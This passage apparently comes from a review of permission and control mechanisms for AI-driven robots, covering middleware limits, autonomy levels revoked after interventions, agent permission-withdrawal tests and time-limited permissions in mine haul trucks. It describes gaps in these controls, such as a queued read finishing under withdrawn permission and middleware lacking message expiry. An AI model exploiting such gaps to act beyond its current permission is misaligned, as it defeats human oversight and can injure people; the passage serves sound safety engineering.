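| *CP²N²* | Outcomes stay "unknown" until established | No tests on physical hardware |

*Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (2026) proposes that robot middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's parts, should enforce limits on an AI model. Developers would declare the range of outputs the model may produce, how much computing time it may use and the conditions in which it should be trusted. But the paper also notes that one current middleware component doesn't support message deadlines or expiry times, so a robot that relied on it to reject old commands would have no protection against them. The receiving controller should therefore check the expiry time itself.

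Eide and Holt's scheme ties permission to performance. A robot that fails to maintain its required standard loses one level of autonomy without any human decision, and a near miss also suspends its permission. To qualify for fairly independent work in a care home, it would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than one intervention per 400 hours. This is weak evidence, because a robot that really needs four times the allowed rate of interventions would still pass a 400-hour trial about 9% of the time. Eide and Holt call their figures informed proposals that deployment evidence should revise. A suspension recorded in an office also has to reach the robot, so their scheme would work better if the permission expired on the robot as well.

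*Nexus* (2026) reports tests of a system for running AI agents across cloud services and local devices. In one set, an agent had to read a file and then write one. When it lacked permission to write, it read the file but wrote nothing in all three attempts. With all permissions withdrawn, it sent the device no commands. In another test, the researchers withdrew permission while a read was waiting in a queue. The read still finished under the earlier permission, although the system checked the later write against the current one. A file read that finishes after permission is withdrawn does little harm, but a queued robot movement that did the same could hurt someone. These were small tests with computer files, so they provide little evidence about heavy machinery.

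The best field evidence comes from an older and simpler system, the driverless haul truck. Australian mines run hundreds of trucks that stop after a few seconds without contact, which in effect gives them a time-limited permission. In both truck incidents the danger came on restart, so a company that adopts time-limited permission for its AI should test how permission is restored at least as thoroughly as how it expires.
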